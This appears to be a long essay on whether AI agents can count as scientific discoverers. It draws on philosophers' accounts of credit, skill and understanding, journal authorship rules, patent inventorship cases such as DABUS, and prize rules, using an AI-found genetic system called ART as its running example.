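
Most stories of discovery have a central character. In 1928, for example, Alexander Fleming returned from a holiday, found mould in a dish of bacteria, and realised that the mould had stopped the bacteria from growing. On the *agent-centred view*, discoveries usually happen this way, with one scientist or a small team doing the important part of the work and succeeding because of their own abilities.

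The philosopher Michael Stuart (2019) lists four elements of a discovery: an agent, an object, a trigger event, and an act in which the trigger prompts the agent to interpret the object. Fleming's trigger was the mouldy dish, and his act was to realise what the mould had done. With ART, the object is the array of repeats, and the trigger came when an AI agent read the DNA beside the gene. The act is harder to identify. The agent did some interpretation when it recognised a pattern and checked whether it was already known, but it couldn't explain what the array was for.

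The philosophers Elinor Clark and Donal Khosrowi argue that this view doesn't work even for Fleming. John Scott Burdon-Sanderson had noticed almost 60 years before Fleming that bacteria didn't grow in the presence of *Penicillium* mould. After Fleming, Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and many others had to work out how to purify penicillin before it was much use.

Clark and Khosrowi also describe an imaginary research assistant called Eric, who knows nothing about biochemistry. Eric follows instructions for calculating a protein's bond angles and the distances between its amino acids, and uses the results to model its structure. He is so fast and accurate that the team would work far more slowly without him. The lead researcher then decides what Eric's results mean. It seems wrong to call Eric the discoverer, since he neither invented the method nor understood the result, but it also seems wrong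 to treat him as a calculator. The agent-centred view allows no role in between. Clark and Khosrowi think AlphaFold is in much the same position as Eric, and that we should treat the two alike.

Their alternative is the *collective-centred view*, on which a whole group makes the discovery and its members deserve different shares of the credit. They suggest six features for judging a contribution, which one can apply to the agents in the enzyme search:

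| Feature | What it asks | The agents that found ART |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Did the contribution make a difference? | Yes. An agent noticed the repeats |
| Redundancy | Could someone else easily have supplied it? | Disputed, since Mestre says his team already knew about them |
| Time and effort | How much work did it take? | 949 sessions, though in less than a day |
| Directness | Did the work lead to this discovery in particular, or only support research in general? | Very direct, unlike the work of keeping the computers running |
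| Originality | Did it add something new? | Probably, as far as the published literature shows |
| Leadership and independence | Who set the direction? | People chose the enzymes and the database, and an agent chose the side path |

No single feature is necessary or sufficient for counting as a discoverer. For example, a discovery may be impossible without funding, but funders rarely count as discoverers, partly because another funder could have paid. Clark and Khosrowi rate AlphaFold highly on everything except leadership. They suggest it may deserve more credit for protein structures than Fleming does for penicillin, because at least seven scientists had noticed penicillin's effect before him.

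An auditor could judge most of these features from logs and reruns. Originality is the main exception, because the training data is usually secret.

The collective-centred view doesn't say how much each feature counts, so people can easily exaggerate their own part. Clark and Khosrowi worry that powerful members of a group will do this unchallenged. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) expects discoveries to come from many agents at several institutions, and warns that credit and money may go unfairly to a few unless contributions are recorded in a structured way. Even people who try to be fair may find it hard to divide credit. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) predicted that researchers would pass ideas back and forth with language models so often that nobody could say afterwards how much the model had contributed.

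Ross King, whose team built the robot scientist Adam, sets a stricter standard in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. He would give an AI substantive credit if there is evidence that it came up with the essential hypothesis, designed the decisive experiment or proof, and produced the central interpretation. The discovery must also be one that probably wouldn't have happened without it. This last condition seems too strict, because many famous scientists would fail it. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each thought of natural selection, so biology would still have got the theory if one of them hadn't. But King usefully suggests weighing human help by its importance. Someone who quietly repairs the AI's reasoning greatly weakens its claim to credit, but replacing a bottle of chemicals doesn't affect it.

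### Skill rather than luck

In 1974, farmers digging a well near Xi'an struck pieces of the Terracotta Army. They found it first, but many people would hesitate to call this a scientific discovery. *Can AI Make Scientific Discoveries?* (2025), by the philosopher Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini, argues that a discovery is an achievement, so it has to express the discoverer's competence in the field. By that standard, the farmers don't qualify, because they weren't using any skill in archaeology. She argues that current AI systems aren't competent enough either.

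The philosopher Ernest Sosa uses an archer to explain the link between success and skill. A shot is *accurate* if it hits the target, *adroit* if it shows skill, and *apt* if it hits because of the skill. Suppose an expert shoots well, but a gust of wind blows the arrow off course and a second gust blows it back. The shot is accurate and adroit, but it isn't apt, because it hit the target by luck.

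Duede and Friedman's *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery* describes how opacity might stop an AI from meeting this condition. A model's output might depend on the features of a problem that matter, or on accidental features that happened to give the right answer. If nobody can see which, we can't tell whether a success comes from competence, so we should suspend judgement.

This is too pessimistic about the adroit part. We find out whether an archer is skilled by watching her shoot, not by examining her nerves. A beginner who hits the target 5% of the time has only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of hitting it six or more times in 20 shots, so someone who does that is almost certainly better than a beginner. The evidence is stronger if she can do it from different distances and with an unfamiliar bow. Similarly, a model that solves many new and varied problems is competent at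 solving them, whatever the mechanism. The problems have to be new because a model that had memorised the answers would do equally well on old ones.

In the binder study, Anthropic chose 15 target proteins, including several that protein designers often use as tests and two novel ones. The success rate was as high as 90% for some targets and 0% for others. The overall rate is strong evidence of skill, but the skill is uneven, so the average is a poor guide to how the models would do on the next target.

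It is harder to show that a particular success was apt. Suppose that 1% of randomly chosen proteins would bind (an invented figure) and that 27% of a model's designs do. Out of 100 designs, about one would have bound by luck, so luck accounts for roughly one of the 27 successes. We can't tell which one, but we can be fairly confident that any given success was due to the model's skill.

An unfair advantage can matter more than chance in deciding whether a system deserves credit. If the prompt contained a strong hint, skilled agents may have succeeded because of the hint rather than their skill, just as a skilled archer may hit the target because of a helpful wind. Rerunning the agents without the hint would show whether it mattered.

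Repeated success can show competence even when nobody can inspect the mechanism. But ART is only one success, and the skill in question is noticing something important that nobody asked about. To measure that skill, researchers could take genetic systems that biologists first described after the model's training ended and hide them among ordinary sequences. They would keep the agents away from the new papers and count the agents' correct reports and false alarms. A good score would make it much more plausible that the agent found ART by skill.

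Some evidence suggests that agents succeed without good reasoning. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* analysed more than 25,000 runs in eight areas of science. In 68% of the transcripts it examined, the agent gathered evidence and then ignored it, and in 71% the agent never revised a belief. On two kinds of task, working out the structure of a molecule and identifying metals in a solution, the chance that an agent succeeded every time fell below 5% within four to six attempts.

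That figure is less damning than it seems, since an archer who hits the target 55% of the time has only a 5% chance of hitting it five times in a row. However, the agents had probably mastered very few problems, because the average would have stayed higher if they had always solved many of them. The models were also much weaker than today's. The study correctly concludes that bad reasoning can't be detected from results alone. Results still show how often an agent succeeds on a given kind of problem, but bad reasoning is a warning that its success may not carry over to a different kind.

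Sometimes the skill belongs to a larger system that includes the model. Duede and Friedman describe how researchers used a language model to find a better method for *online bin packing*, the problem of fitting items that arrive one at a time into as few bins as possible. A common method is to put each item in the fullest bin that has room for it. If one bin has 4 units of space left, another has 6, and an item of size 3 arrives, this method picks the first bin and leaves a gap of 1 that may never be filled. The researchers had the model write rules for scoring bins, and a separate program tested the rules on sample problems. The model then tried to improve the better rules, over roughly a million rounds. The final rule packs items tightly but tends to avoid small gaps, and nobody had thought of it before.

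Most of the model's individual attempts were guesses, but the system reliably kept the ones that worked, so the discovery as a whole wasn't luck. The system relied heavily on a testing program to identify the successful attempts, and the researchers who wrote that program deserve a good share of the credit.

Duede and Friedman go further, arguing that a discoverer doesn't need competence at all. Their main example is Jocelyn Bell Burnell. In 1967, as a second-year PhD student, she noticed odd "scruff" on the charts from a new radio telescope. She couldn't explain it, but she kept collecting data and took it to her supervisor, Antony Hewish. The scruff turned out to be the signal from the first known pulsar. Duede and Friedman propose that a discoverer is anyone or anything that reveals a gap in our knowledge or bridges one.

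The example shows that a discoverer doesn't need to understand the theory, but she may still need skill. Bell Burnell had studied enough charts to know that this signal was unlike the others, which is a real but narrow skill. The Terracotta Army is also a problem for the proposal, since the farmers' well revealed a gap in what archaeologists knew. Duede and Friedman reply that the farmers exposed the figures by accident. That seems right, but it reintroduces the distinction between skill and luck.

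### Understanding the find

Kuhn used the history of oxygen to show how hard it is to name a single discoverer, and it also suggests that skill isn't enough. Priestley collected the gas in 1774 by heating red mercury oxide, but he thought it was nitrous oxide. The next year he decided it was air with less than the usual amount of phlogiston, a substance that chemists believed burning things gave off. Kuhn pointed out that if holding the gas were enough, everyone who ever bottled ordinary air would have discovered oxygen. He thought that discovering a new kind of thing means recognising "both that something is and what it is". Lavoisier came closer to recognising what the gas was, but he wrongly believed that oxygen made acids acidic. None of the candidates fully understood what they had found, so it is hard to say how much understanding a discoverer needs.

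Biologists raised a similar objection to ART in 2026. According to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim*, Lucas Harrington argued in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. The history of CRISPR supports him. Researchers in Japan noticed its repeats in the bacterium *E. coli* in 1987, which is roughly the stage ART has reached, but it took another twenty years before experiments showed that CRISPR defends bacteria against viruses.

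Harrington's objection is a good reason to describe the find modestly, but it concerns what was discovered, not whether a machine can be the discoverer. If the real discovery is ART's function, Anthropic's biologists haven't made it either. The researchers who noticed the CRISPR repeats still deserve credit for noticing them, and the agents could deserve the same kind of credit for noticing ART. Harrington seems to allow that an AI might one day do more, since he wants companies to set a high bar now so that people will appreciate it when an AI discovers a fundamentally new biological mechanism.

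An AI agent's understanding is easier to test than the origin of its idea. The reasons it gives may not be the reasons it acted on, but researchers could ask it what would happen to the phage if it lost the array, or if the partner gene came from a different virus, and then do the experiments. If the agent kept predicting correctly in unfamiliar cases, it would have at least the practical part of understanding, even if nobody knew how it had arrived at the idea.

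Another test is whether the system can teach people what it has found. In 1988, the computer scientist Donald Michie described *ultra-strong* machine learning, in which a program explains what it has learned well enough that people do measurably better than they would by studying the data alone. King cites a 2018 experiment by Stephen Muggleton and colleagues that met this standard. People couldn't reliably work out a relation from examples, but they could apply it to new cases after reading the definition a program had learned.

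A system could pass both tests without understanding anything the way a person does. On the agent-centred view, that might rule it out as a discoverer. On the collective-centred view, only someone in the group needs to understand the result, so Eric can deserve a share of the credit.

It is also possible that nobody will ever understand a machine's answer. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) points out that philosophers could treat discovery and understanding as one human practice when only people made discoveries. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that human understanding is itself an aim of science, so reliable answers from a machine would not be enough. I agree that such answers leave science unfinished, but that is a reason to keep working on them, not to deny that the machine found them.

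### Answering for the claim

Colleagues expect a scientist who publishes a claim to defend it, or to correct it if it is wrong, and her reputation suffers if she was careless. An AI system can't lose its job or a professional licence, and it can't compensate anyone its mistakes have harmed, so people can hold its developers to account but not the system itself.

Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues argued in 2023 for a *credit–blame asymmetry*, in which people can deserve full blame for bad work they produced with AI but not full credit for good work. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) calls the argument influential, and *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) describes the situation as "losing on both sides". The asymmetry arises because blame and credit have different conditions. A scientist who publishes an agent's result without checking it deserves blame if the result is false, because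 she should have checked, but little praise if it is true, because she did hardly anything.

The asymmetry is weaker for someone who does more. A biologist who chooses a good question and spends a month trying to prove the agent wrong earns credit for both, whoever had the idea. She is also much less open to blame if the result later fails for a reason she couldn't have foreseen.

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm describe a related problem, the *achievement gap*. As machines take over the difficult parts of a job, people have less chance to achieve anything by doing it. If machines can't achieve things either, a valuable result may be nobody's achievement. It is the counterpart of the better-known *responsibility gap*, in which a machine causes harm and nobody seems to deserve the blame.

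The size of the achievement gap depends on who can receive credit. On the collective-centred view, much of the gap disappears, because the people who built the model, wrote the brief and tested the results each have a share. Some people would leave the remaining part, which only the machine did, unassigned because a machine can't enjoy recognition or use it to get a job. In reply, Clark and Khosrowi imagine Carol, a key contributor who hates attention, and Jess, who contributed less but would love it. It would be odd to give Jess more of the credit for that reason. We also credit scientists who have died, who can't benefit from it either. Giving the machine's share to its users would be like crediting someone for a book that a ghost-writer wrote.

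This reply works for credit as a record of who did what. It works less well for credit as a reward, and Clark and Khosrowi accept that people may have a better claim to rewards. Accountability can also be separated from credit. A dead scientist can't correct her last paper, but her colleagues can answer for it without taking over the credit. People could answer for an AI's work in the same way, and journals have their own rules about whose name goes on the paper.

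Opacity doesn't remove anyone's responsibility. A scientist can answer for a claim by giving the evidence for it, even if she doesn't know how the agent thought of it. But opacity makes it harder to decide who is at fault when something goes wrong. King suggests that responsibility should depend on who had control, knowledge and the ability to prevent harm. If a developer knows about a weakness in its model that a user can't see, much of the blame belongs to the developer.

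Companies may gain more from their models' successes than they lose from their models' failures. An announcement that Claude made a discovery also advertises the company that sells Claude. If the discovery turns out to be wrong, the company can say that models make mistakes and users should check their output. A company that wants its model to get credit for successes should be equally willing to publish the model's failures.

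### Only an instrument?

Denying that an AI contributes anything of its own could avoid most of these problems. James O'Donnell's MIT Technology Review article, published in Japanese as *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, criticises AI companies for presenting their systems as discoverers rather than as tools like microscopes. Some critics think presenting AI as a discoverer clashes with how science works, because new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing collection of tools. In Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?*, the computer scientist Jennifer Listgarten also compares AI to the microscope.

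The comparison shows that being indispensable and reliable isn't enough to earn credit. A good microscope is reliable, and nobody could have seen bacteria without one, but we credit Antonie van Leeuwenhoek with the discovery rather than his lenses.

The strongest reply is that a microscope leaves the important judgements to the person using it. Van Leeuwenhoek had to decide what to put under the lens and recognise that the moving specks were alive. In the enzyme search, an agent decided which stretch of DNA to read and recognised that the pattern in it was unusual. If a person deserves credit for judgements like these, anyone who denies the agent credit needs a better reason than that it is a machine.

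The people who made the model designed how it learned, but not what it learned from the data. This weakens a possible defence of the instrument view, that the model's judgements belong to its makers. Clark and Khosrowi point out that our parents and teachers don't own our achievements, though we couldn't have managed without them. The fact that an agent was pursuing someone else's goal is also a weak reason to deny it credit. In *AI Can’t Do Science…And Neither Can Other Humans* (2025), 4gravitons imagines telling an AI to do "good physics" and getting hypotheses that its maker had never thought of. A PhD student can also make a discovery while working towards a goal that her supervisor set.

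The line between instruments and discoverers isn't always clear. Duede and Friedman say that a calculator isn't a discoverer because it only speeds up a method that people already have, while the bin-packing system found a solution they lacked. But some systems that seem very like instruments have also found solutions that people lacked. In 2014, the physicist Mario Krenn and his fellow students had spent months trying to design an experiment to observe a particular quantum state. Krenn wrote a program called Melvin to combine standard laboratory parts into new experiments, and it produced a design overnight. The design was asymmetric, although the state they wanted was symmetric, and Krenn's adviser, Anton Zeilinger, thought the team had missed it because of some bias. It took four more years to make the experiment work. Another member of the team, Robert Fickler, told Quanta Magazine that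 he felt they could have come up with the design themselves, but acknowledged that they hadn't.

Melvin found a design that a group of physicists had missed, but Krenn deserves most of the credit because he had given the program the target state and the kind of parts it could use. The case for crediting a machine gets stronger as it makes more of the judgements that nobody specified in advance. By that standard, the agent that noticed ART has a better claim to credit than Melvin, even though Melvin's design worked and nobody yet knows what ART does.

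### Objections that agents have outgrown

Many arguments against AI discoverers date from before today's agents. When Clark and Khosrowi assessed AlphaFold in 2022, they accepted that it had several limitations, some of which no longer apply:

| Objection | AlphaFold | Agents of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It knows only one narrow task | True | No longer true |
| It can't follow up on its own results | True | No longer true, since agents in the enzyme search opened new tasks as they went |
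| It doesn't choose the question | True | Still mostly true of the main question, but agents choose many smaller ones |
| It doesn't interpret its results | True | Agents do interpret them, but often badly |

José Penadés, whose laboratory tested Google's co-scientist, told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that asking the question is "the most valuable thing", and that he didn't know whether a machine could ask a very good one. People still chose the main question in the best-known cases of 2026. A mathematician asked for a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and Anthropic's researchers decided to look for reverse transcriptases. This partly reflects how people use agents, since few laboratories would give one a large budget and no instructions. King lists choosing important questions among the things people still do better, but he expects the division of work to change. Working on someone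 else's question reduces an agent's share of the credit but doesn't eliminate it, since plenty of scientists have made discoveries that way.

The objection about interpretation is more serious, because both Kosmos and the 936 agents went wrong most often when interpreting their results. An agent that finds a pattern but misreads it may still deserve credit for finding it, as Priestley does for the gas, but the person who corrects the reading deserves credit for the correction.

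Bergamaschi Ganapini also thinks a discoverer needs some insight into their own competence, so that they know when to trust their judgement. This would be demanding for many people too. Testers can measure it without looking inside the model by asking an agent how confident it is in each finding, then checking whether about 80% of the findings it rates at 80% turn out to be true. AlphaFold's developers ran this kind of test on its confidence scores for protein structures. Nobody has yet published a comparable record of how well agents judge the importance of their findings.

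## How do journals, patent offices and prize-givers assign credit?

The ART preprint's title includes the words "Autonomous AI agents discover", but its byline lists six people. Almost any journal would require human authors, because a byline identifies who is accountable for a paper as well as who did the work. Journals and most patent offices refuse to name an AI as an author or inventor, though for different reasons, and prize-givers are only starting to consider the question. Hardly any of them give as a reason that the source of an AI's ideas cannot be inspected.

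### Who may be an author

In the winter of 2022–23, some researchers listed ChatGPT as a co-author, and journals hurried to write rules. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* reports that Jenkins and Lin thought an AI system could be an author if it contributed enough to the research, while Thorp thought scientists shouldn't even use one to prepare a manuscript. Most journals settled on a compromise that lets scientists use AI if they disclose it but forbids them to name it as an author.

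The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023), which advises journals, gave the usual reason for not accepting an AI tool as an author, which is that it can't take responsibility for the work. It also isn't a legal entity, so it can't declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement. The American Mathematical Society adopted the same statement in *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, so the rule extends beyond medicine and biology.

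The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE, 2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026. *Use of AI by Authors* says that chatbots can't be authors because they can't be responsible for the "accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". Authors must describe how they used AI, both in the cover letter and in the paper, and may not cite AI-generated material as a primary source. Journals may treat a failure to disclose as misconduct. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) now counts undisclosed AI involvement as a reason to retract a paper, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*.

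Under these rules, a model would be ineligible even if people could inspect it completely. But opacity does make it harder for authors to rule out plagiarism. ICMJE expects them to be able to assert that their paper contains none, including in anything the AI produced. They usually can't search the model's training data for an uncredited source, so they have to make that assertion without being sure.

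### Why authors have to be responsible

In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (*Frontiers in Genetics*, October 2026), Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock defend the rule against the objection that agents now do the work of scientists. They distinguish causing something from being morally responsible for it. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop causes the damage, but we don't blame the child, who can't yet act on moral principles. We might blame a parent who should have been watching.

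Resnik and colleagues think that current AI agents, like young children, are not morally responsible for their actions. To be morally responsible for an action, one must have caused it, be a moral agent, and have had a duty that applied to it. A moral agent understands its duties and has its own motivation to fulfil them. Resnik and colleagues see too little evidence that current AI has the capacities this requires, such as consciousness, self-awareness and the ability to feel guilt. They accept that some philosophers set a lower bar for moral agency, and that future AI systems might meet the higher one.

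A paper needs authors who can answer for it if its data turn out to be unreliable. Authors also have to consent to publication, and Resnik and colleagues argue that only a moral agent can give valid consent. They also object to calling AI agents "scientists", because they regard science as a community whose members agree to live by shared values.

They give scientists who use these agents three duties:

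- **Oversight.** Scientists should stay involved throughout the project and treat the agent as if it were a graduate student who will make mistakes.
- **Disclosure.** They should report what the agent did, along with its name, version and training data.
- **Accountability.** After publication, they should answer questions, share data and code, correct errors, and respond to allegations of misconduct.

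Most users can't report what data an agent was trained on. Scientists are more strictly accountable for an agent's work than for a human assistant's. We don't usually hold a supervisor fully responsible when a student fabricates data, because the student can take the blame. An agent can't, so Resnik and colleagues would hold the scientist responsible for its fabrication. They think anyone who publishes an agent's research without reviewing the output is reckless, and recklessness can be enough for a finding of misconduct under US federal rules.

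This is a sensible way to assign blame, but it doesn't show that the agent deserves no credit. Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, agrees that an AI can't answer for a paper but argues that scientific authors don't have to. In a large collaboration, for example, a statistician may be unable to defend the microscopy. Levy suggests that journals could drop responsibility as a condition of authorship, or keep it and exclude AI, which would also mean changing how they treat many human authors. They could also require each author to take responsibility only for their own contribution. An agent might meet that condition if responsibility means giving reasons for a choice, but not if it means bearing the consequences.

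An agent may do nearly everything, so that no person has done enough to qualify as an author. Resnik and colleagues say that people should then do more, preferably from the start, but otherwise by auditing the data, reproducing the experiments or looking for another interpretation. Much of this would be useful, since good checking is scarce. But if someone joins at the end to give the paper an eligible author, readers still won't learn from the byline where the idea came from.

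### A conference for AI authors

Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, reversed the usual rule by requiring the AI to be the main contributor, "akin to a sole first author", according to its website. People could offer ideas, check results and give feedback, but the organisers excluded papers that relied heavily on laboratory work by people.

*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports what people contributed to the papers submitted to Agents4Science. Each team had to estimate the human and AI shares of four stages: forming the hypothesis, designing and running the experiment, analysing the data, and writing the paper. The organisers received 315 submissions, of which 62 were incomplete. Three language models reviewed the other 253, human experts read the 79 with the highest scores, and the organisers accepted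 48.

| What the teams reported | All complete submissions | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| AI did at least 95% of every stage | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| AI did more than half of every stage | 56.7% | 55.3% |

Bianchi and colleagues take the drop in the first row as a sign that better papers tended to involve people more. They may be right, but the numbers are so small that the drop could easily be luck. About 7 of the roughly 59 submissions that were almost entirely AI work were accepted (12%), compared with 21% of the rest. The second row barely changes.

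Even at a conference designed for AI authors, people often contributed to the ideas, and they did less in the later stages. According to Scimex, AI did almost all the work on the hypothesis in less than a third of submissions, and almost all the writing in more than half.

Nobody audited these estimates, and the teams had a reason to exaggerate the AI's share, because the conference didn't accept work done mainly by people. Elsewhere, researchers have a reason to understate it. Bianchi and colleagues say they held the conference partly because researchers often hide how they use AI.

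The submissions also showed why journals want a responsible person. An automated check flagged about 56% of them for having at least one possibly invented reference. The AI first authors couldn't be embarrassed by this or write to the editor, so their human co-authors had to deal with it.

### The idea in the inventor's mind

A scientist can become an author of a paper by running an experiment or analysing data, but to be an inventor on a patent she has to contribute to the idea. US courts call this conception and define it as the formation in the inventor's mind of "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". In its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) adds that the inventor must have a specific solution to the problem, not just a general goal or research plan. The idea must be clear enough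 that someone with ordinary skill in the field could carry it out without extensive research.

Patent law gives credit for idea generation, a stage that people can't inspect in a model or a person. Courts therefore rely on outward evidence, such as whether the inventor could describe the invention in detail. An agent could do rather well by that standard, because its transcript would show when it first wrote down a complete design, probably more reliably than a laboratory notebook would.

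US law allows only natural persons to be inventors, so an AI agent cannot be named as one on a US patent. The USPTO accepts that AI systems can "generate ideas" but treats them as tools of the human who conceived the invention, like laboratory equipment or software.

This leaves a difficulty when no human conceived the invention. Suppose a biologist asks a model for a protein that binds to a target, and the model replies with an amino acid sequence that works. The biologist had the goal, but the model supplied the specific solution, and it isn't clear that she conceived it by reading it. The USPTO cites an 1853 ruling on Samuel Morse's telegraph, in which the Supreme Court said it made no difference whether an inventor got his information from books or from talking to experts. But Morse combined what he learned into an invention of his own, while the biologist received a complete sequence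 from the model.

In February 2024, the office issued guidance that applied a test for joint inventors, called the *Pannu* factors, to people who invent with AI. Among other things, the test requires each inventor to make a contribution that is significant when measured against the whole invention, and to do more than explain what is already known. The office withdrew that approach in November 2025. It reasoned that an AI isn't a person, so someone working with one has no joint inventor to be compared with. That person must now meet the ordinary standard of conception alone.

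### The DABUS cases

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler has filed patent applications around the world for inventions he attributes to his AI system, DABUS. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, held that an inventor must be a natural person. Britain's Supreme Court agreed unanimously in December 2023, but did not decide whether an advance made by an autonomous machine should be patentable (Insurance Journal, 2023).

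Neither ruling depended on how DABUS worked, so Thaler would have lost even if he could have explained every step by which it designed the container.

Other countries have mostly reached the same result. According to Mondaq, Canada's Patent Appeal Board thought treating an AI as an inventor would be a "radical departure" from what the legislation meant, and Thaler has appealed. The Artificial Inventor Project, which is behind the applications, reports that the European Patent Office's Legal Board of Appeal upheld another refusal in February 2026. The project also lists rejections under appeal in Brazil, Canada, China, New Zealand and South Korea, and patents granted in South Africa, Germany and Switzerland.

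A granted patent doesn't necessarily mean that the office accepted an AI inventor. South Africa granted a patent naming Stephen Thaler's AI system, DABUS, as the inventor, but it doesn't examine the substance of applications. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the application had to name a human inventor, though it let Thaler name himself and add that he had prompted DABUS to create the invention.

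Thaler has also failed to win copyright for a work that he said his software had created. In March 2026, the US Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal (Holland & Knight, 2026).

### When the records don't show a human inventor

Companies that use AI will usually name a person on the patent application, and the USPTO presumes that the named inventors are the actual inventors. A competitor can still challenge the patent later.

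In *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, which the Federal Circuit decided in April 2026, a company wanted to add an inventor it had left off its patents. The law required notice and a hearing for the missing inventor, but nobody could find that person. Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026) explains that this made the correction impossible, and the company couldn't save the patents.

IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) applies this to research with AI. A project's records may show that many people worked on it without showing that any of them conceived the invention. The owner then can't name an inventor in a correction, so the gap in the records can become a reason to cancel the patent. The law firm Nixon Peabody warns that even one claim (a numbered statement defining what the patent covers) without a human inventor might invalidate the whole patent, including claims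 to which people did contribute. 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a summary of the firm's advice, adds that the USPTO's guidance doesn't bind the courts and that judges have yet to rule on its approach.

The firm advises inventors to keep their prompts as evidence. A researcher who gives an AI genetic data from patients with a particular cancer and asks it for genes that meet specific conditions can argue that the AI only carried out her idea. If she asks it to find possible treatments in all the available cancer data, she needs to show that she did something creative afterwards, such as selecting and testing the results. When nobody can show this, a company may be better off keeping the invention secret.

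A company may have good commercial reasons to describe the same project in two ways. Anthropic says its scientists gave the enzyme search "only high-level direction", which makes Claude look impressive. If someone tried to patent something the agents had designed under such direction, a competitor could quote the phrase as evidence that the people had only a research plan. The biologists would have a much stronger case for a patent if they worked out for themselves how to turn ART into a gene-editing tool.

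### Prizes

In 2024, the Nobel committee for chemistry gave half the prize to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for predicting protein structures with AlphaFold. This was easier than crediting an AI agent with a discovery, because the committee could reward them for building the system without deciding who deserves credit for each structure it predicts.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, has a harder case because AI had a large part in solving two of them in 2026. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In November, Levent Alpöge announced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

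The Clay Mathematics Institute (2022) considers a solution only after an approved outlet has published it, two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it, so it can't award a prize for either result before the autumn of 2028. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute said it wrote the rules when computers were much less capable, but that it still stands by the thinking behind them. A solution has to be correct, and it also has to win "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

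A computer check can settle the first of these but not the second. What matters here is whether the proof is opaque, not whether the model is. If mathematicians come to understand a proof of the Riemann hypothesis thoroughly, not knowing how the idea arose makes no difference to that requirement.

Where the idea came from matters more when the institute decides who gets the credit. theHigherGeometer (2026), a commenter on the social network Mathstodon, quotes a rule under which the institute may recognise earlier published insights that a solution crucially depends on, either by mentioning their authors in the citation or by giving them a share of the award. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on recent Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that OpenAI's solution closely follows a strategy from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. The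 commenter, assuming that an AI can't receive the prize, imagines it going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

The rule is less helpful for unpublished work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent nearly a year working with Alpöge on related problems, using OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on their sessions, which contained drafts, and got no answer. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before its public release, but it accepts that it may have used data from their sessions, with identifying details removed, to improve its models. A prize committee could compare the solution with published papers, but it would need OpenAI's records to trace any influence from the pair's sessions.

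OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize. That avoids an argument over the money, but the institute may still have to decide whose names belong in the citation.

### Four ways to record what an AI did

Journals could change their rules much more easily than patent offices, which have to follow the law. The invented wording below shows how a paper on ART might look under each main option.

| Option | What readers would see |
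|---|---|
| Authorship | Claude Mythos 5 in the list of authors |
| Named contribution | "Claude Mythos 5 noticed the repeats and searched the literature. The human authors chose the enzymes and designed the laboratory tests." |
| Disclosure | "We used Claude Mythos 5 to search a sequence database." |
| Human team alone | Six names, and no mention of Claude |

The argument for listing an agent as an author is that readers look at the byline to see who did the work. When an agent did most of it, leaving the agent out gives people credit they haven't earned. But the agent can't consent to publication or answer for mistakes, and naming it might encourage the human authors to blame it for their own. Readers would also learn little from the name, because a popular model could appear on a million papers, having had the main idea in some and tidied the grammar in others.

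Naming an agent's contribution records what it did, while people remain the authors and answer for the work. A reader can see that the agent noticed the pattern and that people tested it. Bianchi and colleagues recommend that journals adopt a stage-by-stage checklist like the one at their conference. Someone has to fill it in honestly, and even then a figure such as "70% AI" may be a guess. Trattner proposes recording decisions during the work, which would help.

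Naming an agent's contributions could also help people judge its later work. Resnik and colleagues, who oppose AI authorship, suggest giving each agent an identifier like an ORCID, the number that distinguishes one researcher from others with the same name. People could then check whether an agent's papers share a particular kind of error. But developers keep updating their agents, so someone would have to decide when an updated agent counts as a new one.

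Disclosure is easy for authors, but "we used Claude" could mean almost anything. *AI and authorship*, a set of norms from September 2026, calls for much more detail, including the tool's version and provider, the dates of use, and the specific tasks. That would help someone trying to repeat the work, but a list of tasks doesn't show which ones mattered. It might include a hypothesis that made the whole study possible alongside translation and formatting.

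Crediting only the human team is simple. Everyone named can answer questions and benefit from recognition, and the AI is treated like a microscope or any other instrument, which isn't listed as a contributor. This works well when the AI did routine calculations, but if it supplied the central idea, the record is misleading and readers can't consider the idea's source when they judge the result.

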